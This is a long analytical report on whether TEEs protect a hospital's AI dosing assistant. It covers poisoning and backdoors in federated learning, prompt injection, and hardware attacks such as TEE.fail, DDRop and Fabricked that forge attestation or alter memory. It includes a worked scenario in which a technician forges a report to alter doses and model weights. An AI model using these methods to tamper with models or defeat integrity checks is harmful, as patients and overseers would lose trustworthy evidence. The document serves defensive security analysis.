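Format and range tests are the simplest checks. They catch a dose typed into the wrong column or a patient aged 430. They would also catch a dose of 200 mg if the drug's maximum were 20 mg, but not a false dose of 20 mg for a patient who should get 2 mg. Simple statistics can miss much cruder attacks. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* describes an attack that corrupted brain or body scans by mixing in random noise with the same average and spread as the original scan. At the highest setting, the noise replaced the scan entirely, and the result would still pass a check of average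 brightness and contrast.

Outlier removal compares each record with the others and deletes the unusual ones. In this project, it could easily delete the patients the hospitals are collaborating to study, because patients with very weak kidneys are rare and need unusual doses.

The hospitals could also build a small trusted dataset by having doctors from all five agree on the correct dose for 500 patients who have consented to share their records. The TEE could then test whether each hospital's update improves the model's doses for those patients, or weight each update by its similarity to one trained on their records, as FLTrust does. This should work well against forgeries that make the model worse in general, but a backdoor would probably survive because none of the 500 records would contain its trigger.

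*Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for hospitals with very different patients. Before training, each hospital sends 1–3% of its records to an enclave. In every round, the enclave computes an update from that sample and discards the hospital's update if the two differ too much. The enclave therefore checks a kidney clinic's update against the clinic's own records instead of those from other hospitals.

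This works against broken computers, as Prakash and colleagues intended. They assume honest hospitals and clean samples. A hospital that forges its records can forge the sample the same way, and the two updates will then agree.

### Five hospitals and one weight

Robust aggregation limits the influence of any one update without identifying which hospital is lying. Suppose the five honest updates to one weight in the dosing model would be 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in one round, but hostile hospitals send −10 instead. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest values.

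| Hostile hospitals | Updates | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| One | −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | −1.16 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Two | −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | −3.40 | −2.70 | 0.9 |
| Three | −10, −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0 | −5.62 | −6.37 | −10 |

One hostile hospital can reverse the direction of the mean, while the median barely moves. Three can set the median to any value they choose. In general, the median stays within the range of the honest updates as long as fewer than half of all updates are hostile.

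That range may still be wide enough for an attacker to poison the model. The single hostile hospital moved the median from 1.1 to 1.0, and it could push it in the same direction every round. If the honest hospitals have very different patients, their updates will be more spread out and the attacker can move the median further.

The aggregator needs to see the individual updates to find their median, so it can't do this if masks hide everything but the total. Prakash and colleagues point out this conflict. A TEE avoids it by decrypting the updates inside the enclave, computing the median there and releasing only the result. If the clients are attested as well, a hostile hospital can't just send −10. It has to invent records that make the genuine program produce a harmful update, which is more work.

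But the TEE doesn't change how many hospitals are hostile. Three of five hospitals are unlikely to conspire, but if they all buy their records software from the same company, an attacker who breaks into that company could falsify the data at all three without any of them knowing. In open projects, one person may be able to register many clients. *Federated Learning* (2021), a review of medical uses, cites research on such "Sybil" attacks. Attestation would show that each client runs the right program on a genuine chip, but not that different people control the clients.

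### Whether the secrecy is worth it

The argument for secrecy is that much of this data would otherwise go unused. Chen and colleagues note that a leak can bring severe fines and hospitals hold data that model developers can't get elsewhere. Companies already use TEEs for this kind of work. Prakash and colleagues report that Meta and others have used them in production to combine updates, and Chen and colleagues list services from Amazon and Snowflake that protect shared data and models.

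Whether TEEs reduce human review depends on what the hospitals would otherwise have done. In ordinary federated learning, nobody outside a hospital sees its records either, so adding TEEs removes no review and makes tampering with training much harder. If the hospitals would otherwise have used a shared archive that doctors from all five could read, they lose the chance for those doctors to review each other's data.

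Even when data is public, people might not inspect it closely. When Gu and colleagues investigated the strange matches for A.J. Buckley, they went through the 1,000 images listed for him in the original public dataset. Only 49.7% showed him, 24.3% were clearly mislabelled, and the rest were no longer available. The errors had remained in the dataset although anyone could have found them. But Gu and colleagues could confirm them only because the images were public.

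The hospitals could keep some human review without opening everything. After each hospital commits to its dataset, the TEE could pick a random sample and show it to a few doctors who are bound by confidentiality. The hospital couldn't choose which records they see or replace the bad ones. If a hospital submitted 100,000 letters and 250 were forged, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one forgery about 92% of the time:

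1 − (1 − 0.0025)^1,000 ≈ 0.92.

At two minutes per letter, reading the sample would take about 33 hours. The patients in it would lose some privacy, so the hospitals would need a legal basis for showing the letters to the reviewers. The reviewers would also have to recognise forgeries. An absurd dose would be easy to spot, but a believable letter about a patient who doesn't exist would be much harder.

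## Attacks that break the hardware's guarantees

Every protection described so far depends on the processor working as designed and on nobody having stolen its signing keys. Since late 2024, researchers have shown that neither can be safely assumed on current server chips from Intel and AMD. Some of their attacks require opening the server and fitting a small circuit board, while others use only software and firmware that a cloud company already controls.

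### One memory cell with two addresses

A TEE's memory protections depend on each address pointing to a different location in memory. BadRAM, an attack published in 2024 by a team that included KU Leuven researchers, makes two addresses point to the same location, which is called memory aliasing. The hypervisor can then change a page through one address while AMD's Reverse Map Table guards it under the other. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, and servers now check for aliases when they boot.

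The KU Leuven researchers got around those checks in 2025 with Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer, a small board placed between a memory module and the rest of the machine. The board creates aliases only after start-up. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the board costs under $50 and lets an attacker read and write the contents of SGX enclaves. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack also affects SEV-SNP and lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory. The attack works only on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5.

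A technician with such a board could restore February's dose after the pharmacy committee corrected it in March. The hospital's counter would not help, because it protects files on disk, and this replay happens in memory after the assistant has loaded and checked the files.

### Stealing the key that signs reports

WireTap and TEE.fail, both from 2025, read the traffic between the processor and its memory without changing it. They exploit the deterministic memory encryption on servers, which always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same bytes. An attacker who has learned the encrypted form of certain values can recognise them later. When a program signs something, the values it fetches depend on its secret key, so the attacker can work out the key from the encrypted traffic.

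WireTap used about $1,000 of equipment on DDR4 memory to extract the key that signs an SGX machine's attestation reports. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, demonstrated a similar attack on DDR5 for under $1,000; earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000. The researchers extracted a key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date. That key certifies other signing keys, so its holder can sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without a TEE. On AMD's newest chips, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's "ciphertext hiding" feature didn't prevent this, because it hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from someone tapping the wires.

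The theft also undermined NVIDIA's confidential mode, although the researchers didn't break into a GPU. A user's trust in the GPU depends on the virtual machine that checks it. Chuang and colleagues could forge a report for that machine and present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed a language-model application's checks while running its workload without any TEE protection.

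Both attacks matter for tampering because whoever holds the stolen key can use it to sign false evidence that an altered program is the approved one, though neither attack itself alters a model or a document.

### Breaking AMD's protection with software

A security processor inside each AMD server chip fills in the Reverse Map Table at start-up. Several attacks interfere with this step without physical access. Schlüter and Shinde showed in RMPocalypse that a single malicious write at the right moment could corrupt the table.

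Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, attacked the connections inside the chip instead. These connections carry the security processor's writes to memory, but the motherboard's firmware configures part of the routing, and the cloud company can replace that firmware. Malicious firmware diverts the writes so they never reach the table, and SEV-SNP starts as if they had succeeded. The hypervisor can then read and write the virtual machine's memory, switch on debug mode after attestation has succeeded, and make a malicious image pass as a trusted one. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a success rate of 100%.

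AMD accepted Fabricked as a vulnerability and issued patches for its Zen 3, 4 and 5 chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10. The score reflects a high impact on integrity and none on secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with the read access that Schlüter and colleagues obtained.

The newest attack of this kind, *Mior* (2026), diverts the security processor's reads as well as its writes. The researchers believed that the processor reads values back to check them, so they sent both to a graphics card under their control, which could return the expected values. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that they could read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose attestation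 reports then described the harmless image. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent the attack. They tested one Zen 5 chip and think Zen 3 and 4 may be vulnerable too.

The fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior, because the two attacks exploit separate flaws. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a third attack from the same research group, which tricks the security processor into writing values that the attacker chose. According to *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, these flaws keep appearing because dozens of components share the routing configuration, and nobody can test every combination or prove them all safe. More attacks of this kind on AMD hardware will therefore probably follow the current patches.

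StackWarp works while the virtual machine is running. Programs keep temporary data and return addresses (the places in the code to go back to) in a region of memory called the stack. A hypervisor can use an undocumented control bit to shift a protected program's position in its stack, which breaks execution integrity directly because it can redirect the program or make it use the wrong data (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker has to run a thread on the same processor core. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *StackWarp* that SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees do not hold while simultaneous multithreading, which lets two threads share a core, is on.

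Skyfall, made public with Mior in November 2026, only reads data. According to *SKYFALL*, it exploits the way AMD chips look up data in their fastest cache. In one test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a virtual machine whose kernel they had modified to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could instead step through the program until the key appeared. A leaked disk key would also threaten the integrity of the hospital's data, because anyone holding it could write false files with valid authentication tags.

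### Dropping writes to memory

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a DDR5 interposer from $159 worth of parts. It makes the memory module discard chosen writes without alerting the processor. The old encrypted value stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX don't check whether memory holds the latest value. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

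On TDX, the researchers dropped the writes with which the TDX module clears a new page table, so that entries prepared in advance stayed in the table. Their own virtual machine could then reach any physical address. What they could do next depended on the integrity mode:

- In logical integrity mode, the default, they could read a victim's memory and corrupt its control data. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, so five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation status never changed.
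- In cryptographic integrity mode, the MAC prevents tampering with another customer's machine. They could still overwrite the launch measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves, so that it passed attestation as somebody else's.

In principle, a dropped write could also leave an old dose in the assistant's private memory. Cryptographic integrity would probably not detect this, because the old value would still match its old MAC. However, the researchers' case studies target page tables and control data, and finding a single dose among terabytes of encrypted memory would be much harder.

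The table compares the attacks. All of them assume that the attacker already controls the host's software.

| Attack | Further access and cost | Platforms | What it breaks | Patch and vendors' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Physical | SEV-SNP | Integrity | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical; under $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Secrecy, integrity, freshness | No fix; Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks |
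| WireTap (2025) | Physical; about $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | Secrecy, attestation | No fix; physical attacks excluded |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical; under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Secrecy, attestation | AMD plans no fix; Intel says microcode can't change the encryption |
| StackWarp (2026) | Software only | SEV-SNP | Integrity, secrecy | Microcode from July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked (2026) | Software only, including motherboard firmware | SEV-SNP | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Firmware for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
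| DDRop (2026) | Physical; $159 | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Freshness; on TDX also secrecy, integrity and attestation | No simple software fix; physical attacks excluded |
| Mior (2026) | Software only, including motherboard firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | SEV-SNP | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall (2026) | Software only | SEV-SNP | Secrecy | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

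### A forged report at the hospital

The hospital uses TDX with cryptographic integrity, so DDRop can't alter its virtual machine directly. Suppose that a technician at the cloud company, who also controls the host's software, fits the interposer to another server and starts a virtual machine there. This machine runs a modified copy of the assistant. The technician overwrites the machine's launch measurement with the one on the hospital's list.

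The rogue machine requests the disk key from the hospital's key server and answers the server's challenge with a fresh report from a genuine Intel chip. The runtime measurements don't expose the fraud, because the rogue software controls which hashes go into the measurement registers and can add the expected ones. The report passes every check, so the key server sends the disk key to the technician.

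With a signing key stolen through TEE.fail, the technician wouldn't need the rogue virtual machine. They could fill in every field of the report and sign it on an ordinary computer.

The technician can now decrypt the discharge letters and the document index. More seriously for the nurse, the technician can add a zero to a dose and save the altered index with a valid authentication tag. The technician can also raise the counter on the hospital's premises, because the counter's server accepts the request as coming from the assistant. When the real assistant restarts, it loads the altered index and detects no tampering.

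The evidence about training fails in the same way. A genuine fine-tuning run reports one hash covering the downloaded model (b), the approved letters (R), the settings (c), the finished weights (w) and the verifier's nonce (n). The technician can train on letters with false doses, obtain different weights w*, and report

d* = H(b ‖ R ‖ c ‖ w* ‖ n).

The hospital recognises b, R and c because it computed those hashes itself. It has never seen the hash of the finished weights, so it accepts w* as the result of training on its own letters. The model server checks the file against w* every time it starts, and the check passes. An Atlas chain would carry the false link forward just as it would a true one, and an audit certificate could report a good score for a model that was never tested.

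| Guarantee | After the forged report |
|---|---|
| Letters, index and weights stay secret | Fails, because the technician has the disk key |
| Nobody can alter stored files unnoticed | Fails, because altered files carry valid tags and version numbers |
| The weights came from the approved letters | Fails, because the report can name any weights |
| The hospital's own copies of the model and letters are the approved ones | Holds, because the hospital can hash them on its own premises |
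| The pharmacy committee signed a guideline | Holds if the signing key is elsewhere, but only when an honest program checks the signature |

The last two guarantees hold because they depend on hashes and signatures made outside the TEE. The hospital could therefore limit the damage by having the committee sign each dose and the ward's own computers check the signature before displaying the dose, although this would not reveal a backdoor in the weights.

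An outside contributor doesn't need to break the TEE to publish a false guideline, but a breach can help the guideline get past the poisoning filter. An attacker who reads the filter's settings from memory can adjust the guideline until it passes.

### Who counts as the attacker

Intel and AMD say their products' security guarantees don't cover the physical attacks. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both companies said this about Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports the same position on DDRop.

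The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects this in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The cloud company owns the building, and customers buy confidential computing so they don't have to trust that company.

Rob Stubbs, one of Schneier's readers, defends the technology, saying its main benefits are protection against malicious code on the same machine and evidence of which software is running. He argues that stopping every physical attack would require tamper-resistant casing, like that of the specialised devices that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys.

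Which side is right depends on whom the customer fears. If the hospital fears an intruder who takes over the hypervisor from abroad, the physical attacks hardly matter, because the intruder can't reach the server. If it fears a dishonest employee, the risk depends largely on how the cloud company divides its work. DDRop requires control of the host's software and brief physical access to the machine, and a well-run company might give no single person both. But if the hospital fears the company itself, or a government that can compel it, one party has everything the attack requires. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access among the realistic routes, along with insiders and tampering during delivery.

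Some systems by design let a potential attacker control the machine. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid attestation report join, wherever their computer is. The five hospitals' project has a milder version of this problem, because in confidential federated learning each hospital may run the training program on its own premises. Attestation was supposed to stop a hostile hospital from sending −10 in place of an honest update, but a hospital that can forge a report from its own machine can send −10 again.

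Fabricked and Mior don't fall under the exclusion of physical attacks. AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware as hostile, and both attacks stay within that model. A customer who accepted all of the model's limits could therefore still have lost every guarantee on an unpatched server.

### Defences and their limits

Patches are the best defense against the software attacks, and attestation lets customers require them. AMD says in a bulletin on an earlier flaw, found by Google researchers, that a virtual machine can confirm through its attestation report that the fix is active. As each patch arrives, a hospital with AMD servers could raise the minimum firmware version that its key server accepts. Old firmware can't pass for a newer version, because AMD derives the signing key partly from the version. However, the hospital can't install the firmware itself. Mior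 became public in mid-November 2026, and AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December, so customers had to stop using affected machines or accept the risk for at least some weeks. Turning off simultaneous multithreading to protect against StackWarp is quicker, but it reduces performance somewhat.

Start-up checks catch only attacks that are visible when the checks run. They were a reasonable response to BadRAM, whose memory aliases already exist at start-up, but Battering RAM was designed to activate only after the checks had finished.

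TDX's cryptographic integrity mode is worth turning on because it blocks DDRop's attacks on other customers' memory. But it doesn't stop the forged launch measurement, and a MAC can't prevent anyone from observing memory traffic. To defeat TEE.fail, the processor would have to encrypt the same data differently each time. Early SGX chips did this for a small protected area. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, and that Intel says it can't change the encryption on existing chips through an update.

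Intel and AMD expect data centres to provide physical security. Locked racks, cameras and inspections of new hardware make an interposer harder to install, but the hospital cannot check these measures remotely. The people with the best opportunity to install one are allowed in the room, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say their board takes minutes to fit.

Customers can also ask for proof of where a machine is. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to accept reports only from chips known to be in trusted data centres. This would stop an outsider who signs reports at home with a key from an unlisted chip. It is much weaker against the data centre's operator, who usually vouches for the location. Reports signed with a key already stolen from a listed chip would also be accepted.

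The hospital's rule already rejects revoked certificates, but revocation only works once someone knows which keys were stolen. Passive listening leaves no trace in the attestation status, and the machine in the TEE.fail experiment was fully trusted when the researchers took its key. Intel could revoke a key that turned up for sale or was used to sign two contradictory reports, but it could do little about a thief who quietly used a key against a single hospital.

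### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer is an older hardware weakness that doesn't depend on TEEs. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and rapidly rereading one row of cells can drain charge from the rows beside it until some bits flip. An attacker can therefore change data without having permission to access it.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete NVIDIA graphics card, an A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The researchers produced eight bit flips across the four memory banks they attacked, then used bit flips to damage five image classifiers. A single flip lowered accuracy by between 56% and 80%.

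A single bit can have such a large effect because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit weight has five bits for its exponent, the power of two that scales the number. Changing the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies an ordinary weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which dominates everything the later layers calculate.

The attacker was another user of the same GPU, and the researchers assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, and that was enough to stop the attacks known at the time, because they produced so few flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the numbers on the same model of card with ECC off:

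| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | What the attackers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged machine-learning models |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the system, with a hardware protection (the IOMMU) off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the system |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the system, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the system, even with ECC on |

GPUThor gets more bit flips by concentrating its reads on the rows next to the target. Across four card models, it found 387 places where two bits flipped in one block, which ECC can detect but not repair, and two places where three bits flipped, which ECC can miss or "correct" to a wrong value. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, each forcing a reset. The researchers estimate one every 20 minutes for the weaker A5000. Since recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes,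 an attacker might keep such a card out of use about half the time.

These results show that ECC can't guarantee the integrity of a model on a shared workstation card. They are weak evidence about confidential GPUs, because all the cards tested belong to a generation that predates NVIDIA's confidential mode. The H100 also uses a different kind of memory, HBM, which may also be vulnerable, as the GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which an earlier version of HBM was. A rule that stops other programs from reading or writing a model's memory wouldn't by itself prevent bit flips, because the attacker only reads neighbouring rows.

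Hashing the weights when the server starts would miss a flip that happened later. The Freivalds check would very probably catch one that changed a result, if the CPU's TEE checked the GPU's products against its own copy of the weights. The hospital can protect itself more simply by renting whole GPUs, so that no other customer's program can run beside its model. An accuracy loss as large as the one GPUHammer measured would also be obvious on the ward within minutes. A more careful attacker would look for flips that plant a backdoor. The GPUHammer paper cites earlier research showing that bit flips can do this, but its own experiments only lowered accuracy.

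## What official guidance, vendors and AI companies claim

The hospital's managers are more likely to read government guidance and product pages than papers on memory interposers. Most of these texts recommend TEEs against threats they do address, but some of the wording overstates what the hardware can do.

### Government guidance and RAND

The NSA guidance of May 2025 recommends TEEs in one of its ten general practices, which tells organisations to "provide secure enclaves for data processing" to keep sensitive information private and unaltered during computation. It names tampering as the threat. The advice is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't mention remote attestation.

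The same passage calls trusted environments "essential" for applications whose decisions depend on accurate data. A TEE can keep the host from changing a dose, but it does so whether or not the dose is correct.

For poisoning, the guidance recommends other controls and doesn't mention enclaves. Organisations should check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, then sign it. They should filter out anomalies before every training run and compare claims with other sources. They can also combine several different models, so that the rest outvote one affected by poisoning. An organisation that lacks the resources to vet web-crawled data should avoid using it for now. The guidance describes filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor".

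Two of its suggestions look weak against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. The first is to add clean training data until it "outnumbers" the poison, but mixing in more clean data made little difference in their experiments. The second is to treat gradual changes in a model's accuracy as natural drift and abrupt ones as a likely attack, but a backdoor may not change accuracy until somebody uses the trigger.

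Under the guidance, suppliers should also provide certificates "attesting" that their systems are free from known compromised data. This attestation is a supplier's promise, not a report signed by hardware. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an appendix to a security guide from the American research institute, puts both kinds under one heading. It lists AI governance software beside Intel TDX and AMD SEV, and describes attestation as assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness, none of which a TDX report establishes by itself.

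RAND adds that TEEs ensure integrity and confidentiality "even if the underlying operating system or software stack is compromised". TEEs are designed to do this when the host's operating system is compromised, but not when the copy of Linux inside the hospital's virtual machine is. The appendix also repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Battering RAM disproved this for SGX. RAND is more careful about AICert, warning readers in August 2025 not to use it in production. It doesn't mention poisoning.

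An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), recommends confidential computing to protect weights from theft. It defines five security levels and strongly recommends TEEs for the top two, which should withstand attackers up to the most capable states. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, summarises RAND's requirements. The TEE must resist physical attacks, generate and keep the key that encrypts the weights, and run only audited code. Current server chips do not meet the first requirement on their own, because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their guarantees.

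### What vendors' pages promise

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes Confidential Containers, open-source software that runs packaged programs inside confidential virtual machines. It works with Kubernetes, a common system for managing such programs across many servers. NVIDIA says the design protects data and models from the host and verifies the software before releasing keys. NVIDIA also says the design doesn't protect against application bugs or an operator who shuts the machine down, and that applications have to secure their own network connections and storage.

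Neither list mentions poisoning. The hospital could fix every bug in its assistant and still have a language model that follows instructions in a document, so indirect prompt injection is only arguably an application vulnerability. The list of exclusions also omits physical attacks on the CPU's memory, although a forged CPU report can undermine trust in the GPU too.

Elsewhere on the page, NVIDIA claims that a model stays encrypted until the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure". The hardware proves less than that, as the unmeasured settings file in Meta's system showed. The word "secure" is also hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's exclusion of application bugs.

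*Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*, a page by the confidential computing vendor Fortanix, comes closer to linking TEEs with poisoning. It warns that attackers can feed a RAG system misleading data, and it also promotes the company's confidential AI product. Fortanix doesn't claim that the product is the remedy, though a hurried reader could easily think so. For remedies, the page refers readers to the security organisation OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications and to NIST's risk management framework.

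Fortanix's claims about speed are less reliable. It puts the performance loss at "often under 5%", which agrees with Asad and Grunseid's results for large models on tuned software but not with their result for a small model on unmodified software. Fortanix also says that confidential computing "mitigates" the bottleneck between CPU and GPU by encrypting the data in transit, but Asad and Grunseid's measurements show that the encryption makes the bottleneck much worse.

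Google Cloud makes a narrower claim for its software that encrypts prompts. It says that once the connection is set up, the client can be confident that the server "is running an authorized workload" in a verified environment. "Authorized" means only that somebody put the workload on a list. The claim is close to what attestation supports, provided that the software binds the attestation report to the connection.

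### Secrecy as the main aim

Apple, Google and Meta have built services that process users' private data on protected servers, and Anthropic has published a design for one. All four mainly promise secrecy.

| System | Main promise | What outsiders can check | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's confidential inference (research design, 2025) | Keep users' data and model weights secret | The published design | No audit of a finished system, since Anthropic had not announced one |
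| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Use personal data only to answer the request, and hide it even from Apple's staff | Software releases and a log of them, with tools for testing | Apple pays outside researchers who report flaws |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Use private data only for the task the user requested | Published hashes of server programs | A timing leak, possible overload attacks and a weakness in the connection protocol |
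| Meta's Private Processing | Hide WhatsApp messages from Meta while a model processes them | A log of software images and prompt hashes kept by Cloudflare | 28 issues in one audit and 21 in another, most of them since fixed |

Integrity mostly serves confidentiality. For example, a WhatsApp user has to know which program will receive a message to know that the program won't copy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also state an integrity goal, which is to stop outsiders from manipulating a user's data. They mention RAG, but treat the retrieved documents as input that the system must keep confidential.

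*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) is a review of Meta's message summaries by the security consultancy NCC Group. It lists seven assurances that Meta wanted the service to meet, including user control, keeping no data after the request, and making it impossible to target one person. None of them is about whether a summary is accurate. If a member of a group chat writes a message that reads like an instruction to the model, the TEE will deliver it intact. Meta runs a second model that checks summaries against its standards, which might catch an offensive summary but would have more trouble with a plausible false one.

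Some of the promises about secrecy are also too strong. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) says the company wants users' trust to be "cryptographically guaranteed". Its design puts a small trusted program, the loader, in a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts data and sends it to the AI chip, while most of the serving software stays outside that machine and can change often. But Anthropic says not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, so for now it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, even though confidential computing is supposed to protect against a dishonest provider. The paper presents the design as early research and doesn't promise a product.

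The accompanying paper claims that disabling debugging features makes it "impossible to monitor or alter execution" inside a TEE, but StackWarp alters execution on AMD chips without a debugger. The paper's later section on risks is more realistic and covers hardware flaws, side channels and stolen signing keys.

### What outsiders can verify

The strength of a public promise depends on who checks the attestation report. In Meta's system, the user's phone checks it. In Google's, the check is done by Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), another NCC Group audit. Borg Prime then issues the server a signed token. The phone encrypts its request with the server's public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server with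 a signed token.

This arrangement protects users from a rogue administrator, which is Google's stated aim. It can't protect them from Google, because Google could have Borg Prime approve an altered server. The hospital would be in the same position if it let the cloud company run its key server. Anderson and colleagues call Google's power unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips that run the model and could add a hidden way to copy data. They are right that users must trust some hardware maker, but an outside verifier would still make it harder to change the software secretly.

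As a first step, Google publishes hashes of the server programs before they handle users' requests. As of November 2025, it also planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Apple lets researchers inspect more. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that they can examine each software release, check the log for consistency and run a release on their own Mac. Apple has also published the source code of selected components. This access lets researchers look for code that would break the promise in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* that personal data will "never be available to anyone other than the user", not even to Apple's staff during processing.

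The service originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that it will also run on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple says it does "not rely solely" on confidential computing there. It keeps a ledger of every machine in the service, and components that could leak user data must have attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen Intel signing key wouldn't be enough to forge all the evidence for such a component. Apple still controls which software its devices trust and promises to publish all of that software. It planned to phase in these protections over a summer preview.

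Bakos Lang and colleagues report that Meta's log includes hashes of the language model's prompts as well as the software images, which is unusual. If xAI had used a similar log and its servers had refused unlogged prompts, the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt would have either appeared in the public log or failed to take effect.

### What the audits found

The audits found few problems with the basic idea of a TEE and many with the software around it. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, of which eight are high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 fully and four partly. It left the other eight, all low or informational, unfixed and explained why.

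One flaw would have allowed tampering as well as spying. When a virtual machine starts, the hypervisor gives it ACPI tables, which describe the available hardware. Trail of Bits found that Meta's measurement didn't cover these tables. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device and made the virtual machine give it access to protected memory. The same attack on the hospital's server could change a dose in memory while the attestation report remained valid. Meta now uses a custom bootloader that verifies the tables, and any change to them alters the measurement.

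NCC Group spent 115 person-days on Meta's system and reported 21 findings, of which Meta had fixed 16 by the end of the review. In one finding, the phone didn't check the age of the log's proof for a software image, so an attacker could have kept using an old image with known flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of the same danger in their own design and call it "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The hospital's key server would need to delete old measurements from its list whenever its engineers fix a serious bug. Otherwise, a cloud administrator could start last year's assistant, receive the disk key and exploit the bug.

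Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks on Meta's servers infeasible as long as the log included the identities of approved machines. They reasoned that physical attacks need custom tools, rare skills and time to experiment. DDRop has since weakened that argument with a cheap board that can be fitted quickly, and Fabricked needs no physical access. The auditors also warned that AMD's and NVIDIA's protections have "imperfect track records", and the attacks published in 2026 support that warning.

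The Google audit took 100 person-days and found less serious problems. The most notable was a timing leak in the relay that hides users' internet addresses, which might let an attacker identify a user. Google replied that traffic from many simultaneous users makes this difficult. The audit excluded the AMD SEV-SNP platform that the protected servers depend on, so its generally favourable verdict covers Google's design but not AMD's hardware.

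### Training data and document collections

None of the four companies describes attestation of training data or of document collections used for retrieval. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude training and fine-tuning from the scope of their paper. The other three companies' public records cover software, prompts or machines. A user can learn from these records which program will handle a message, but not which documents shaped the model's answer.

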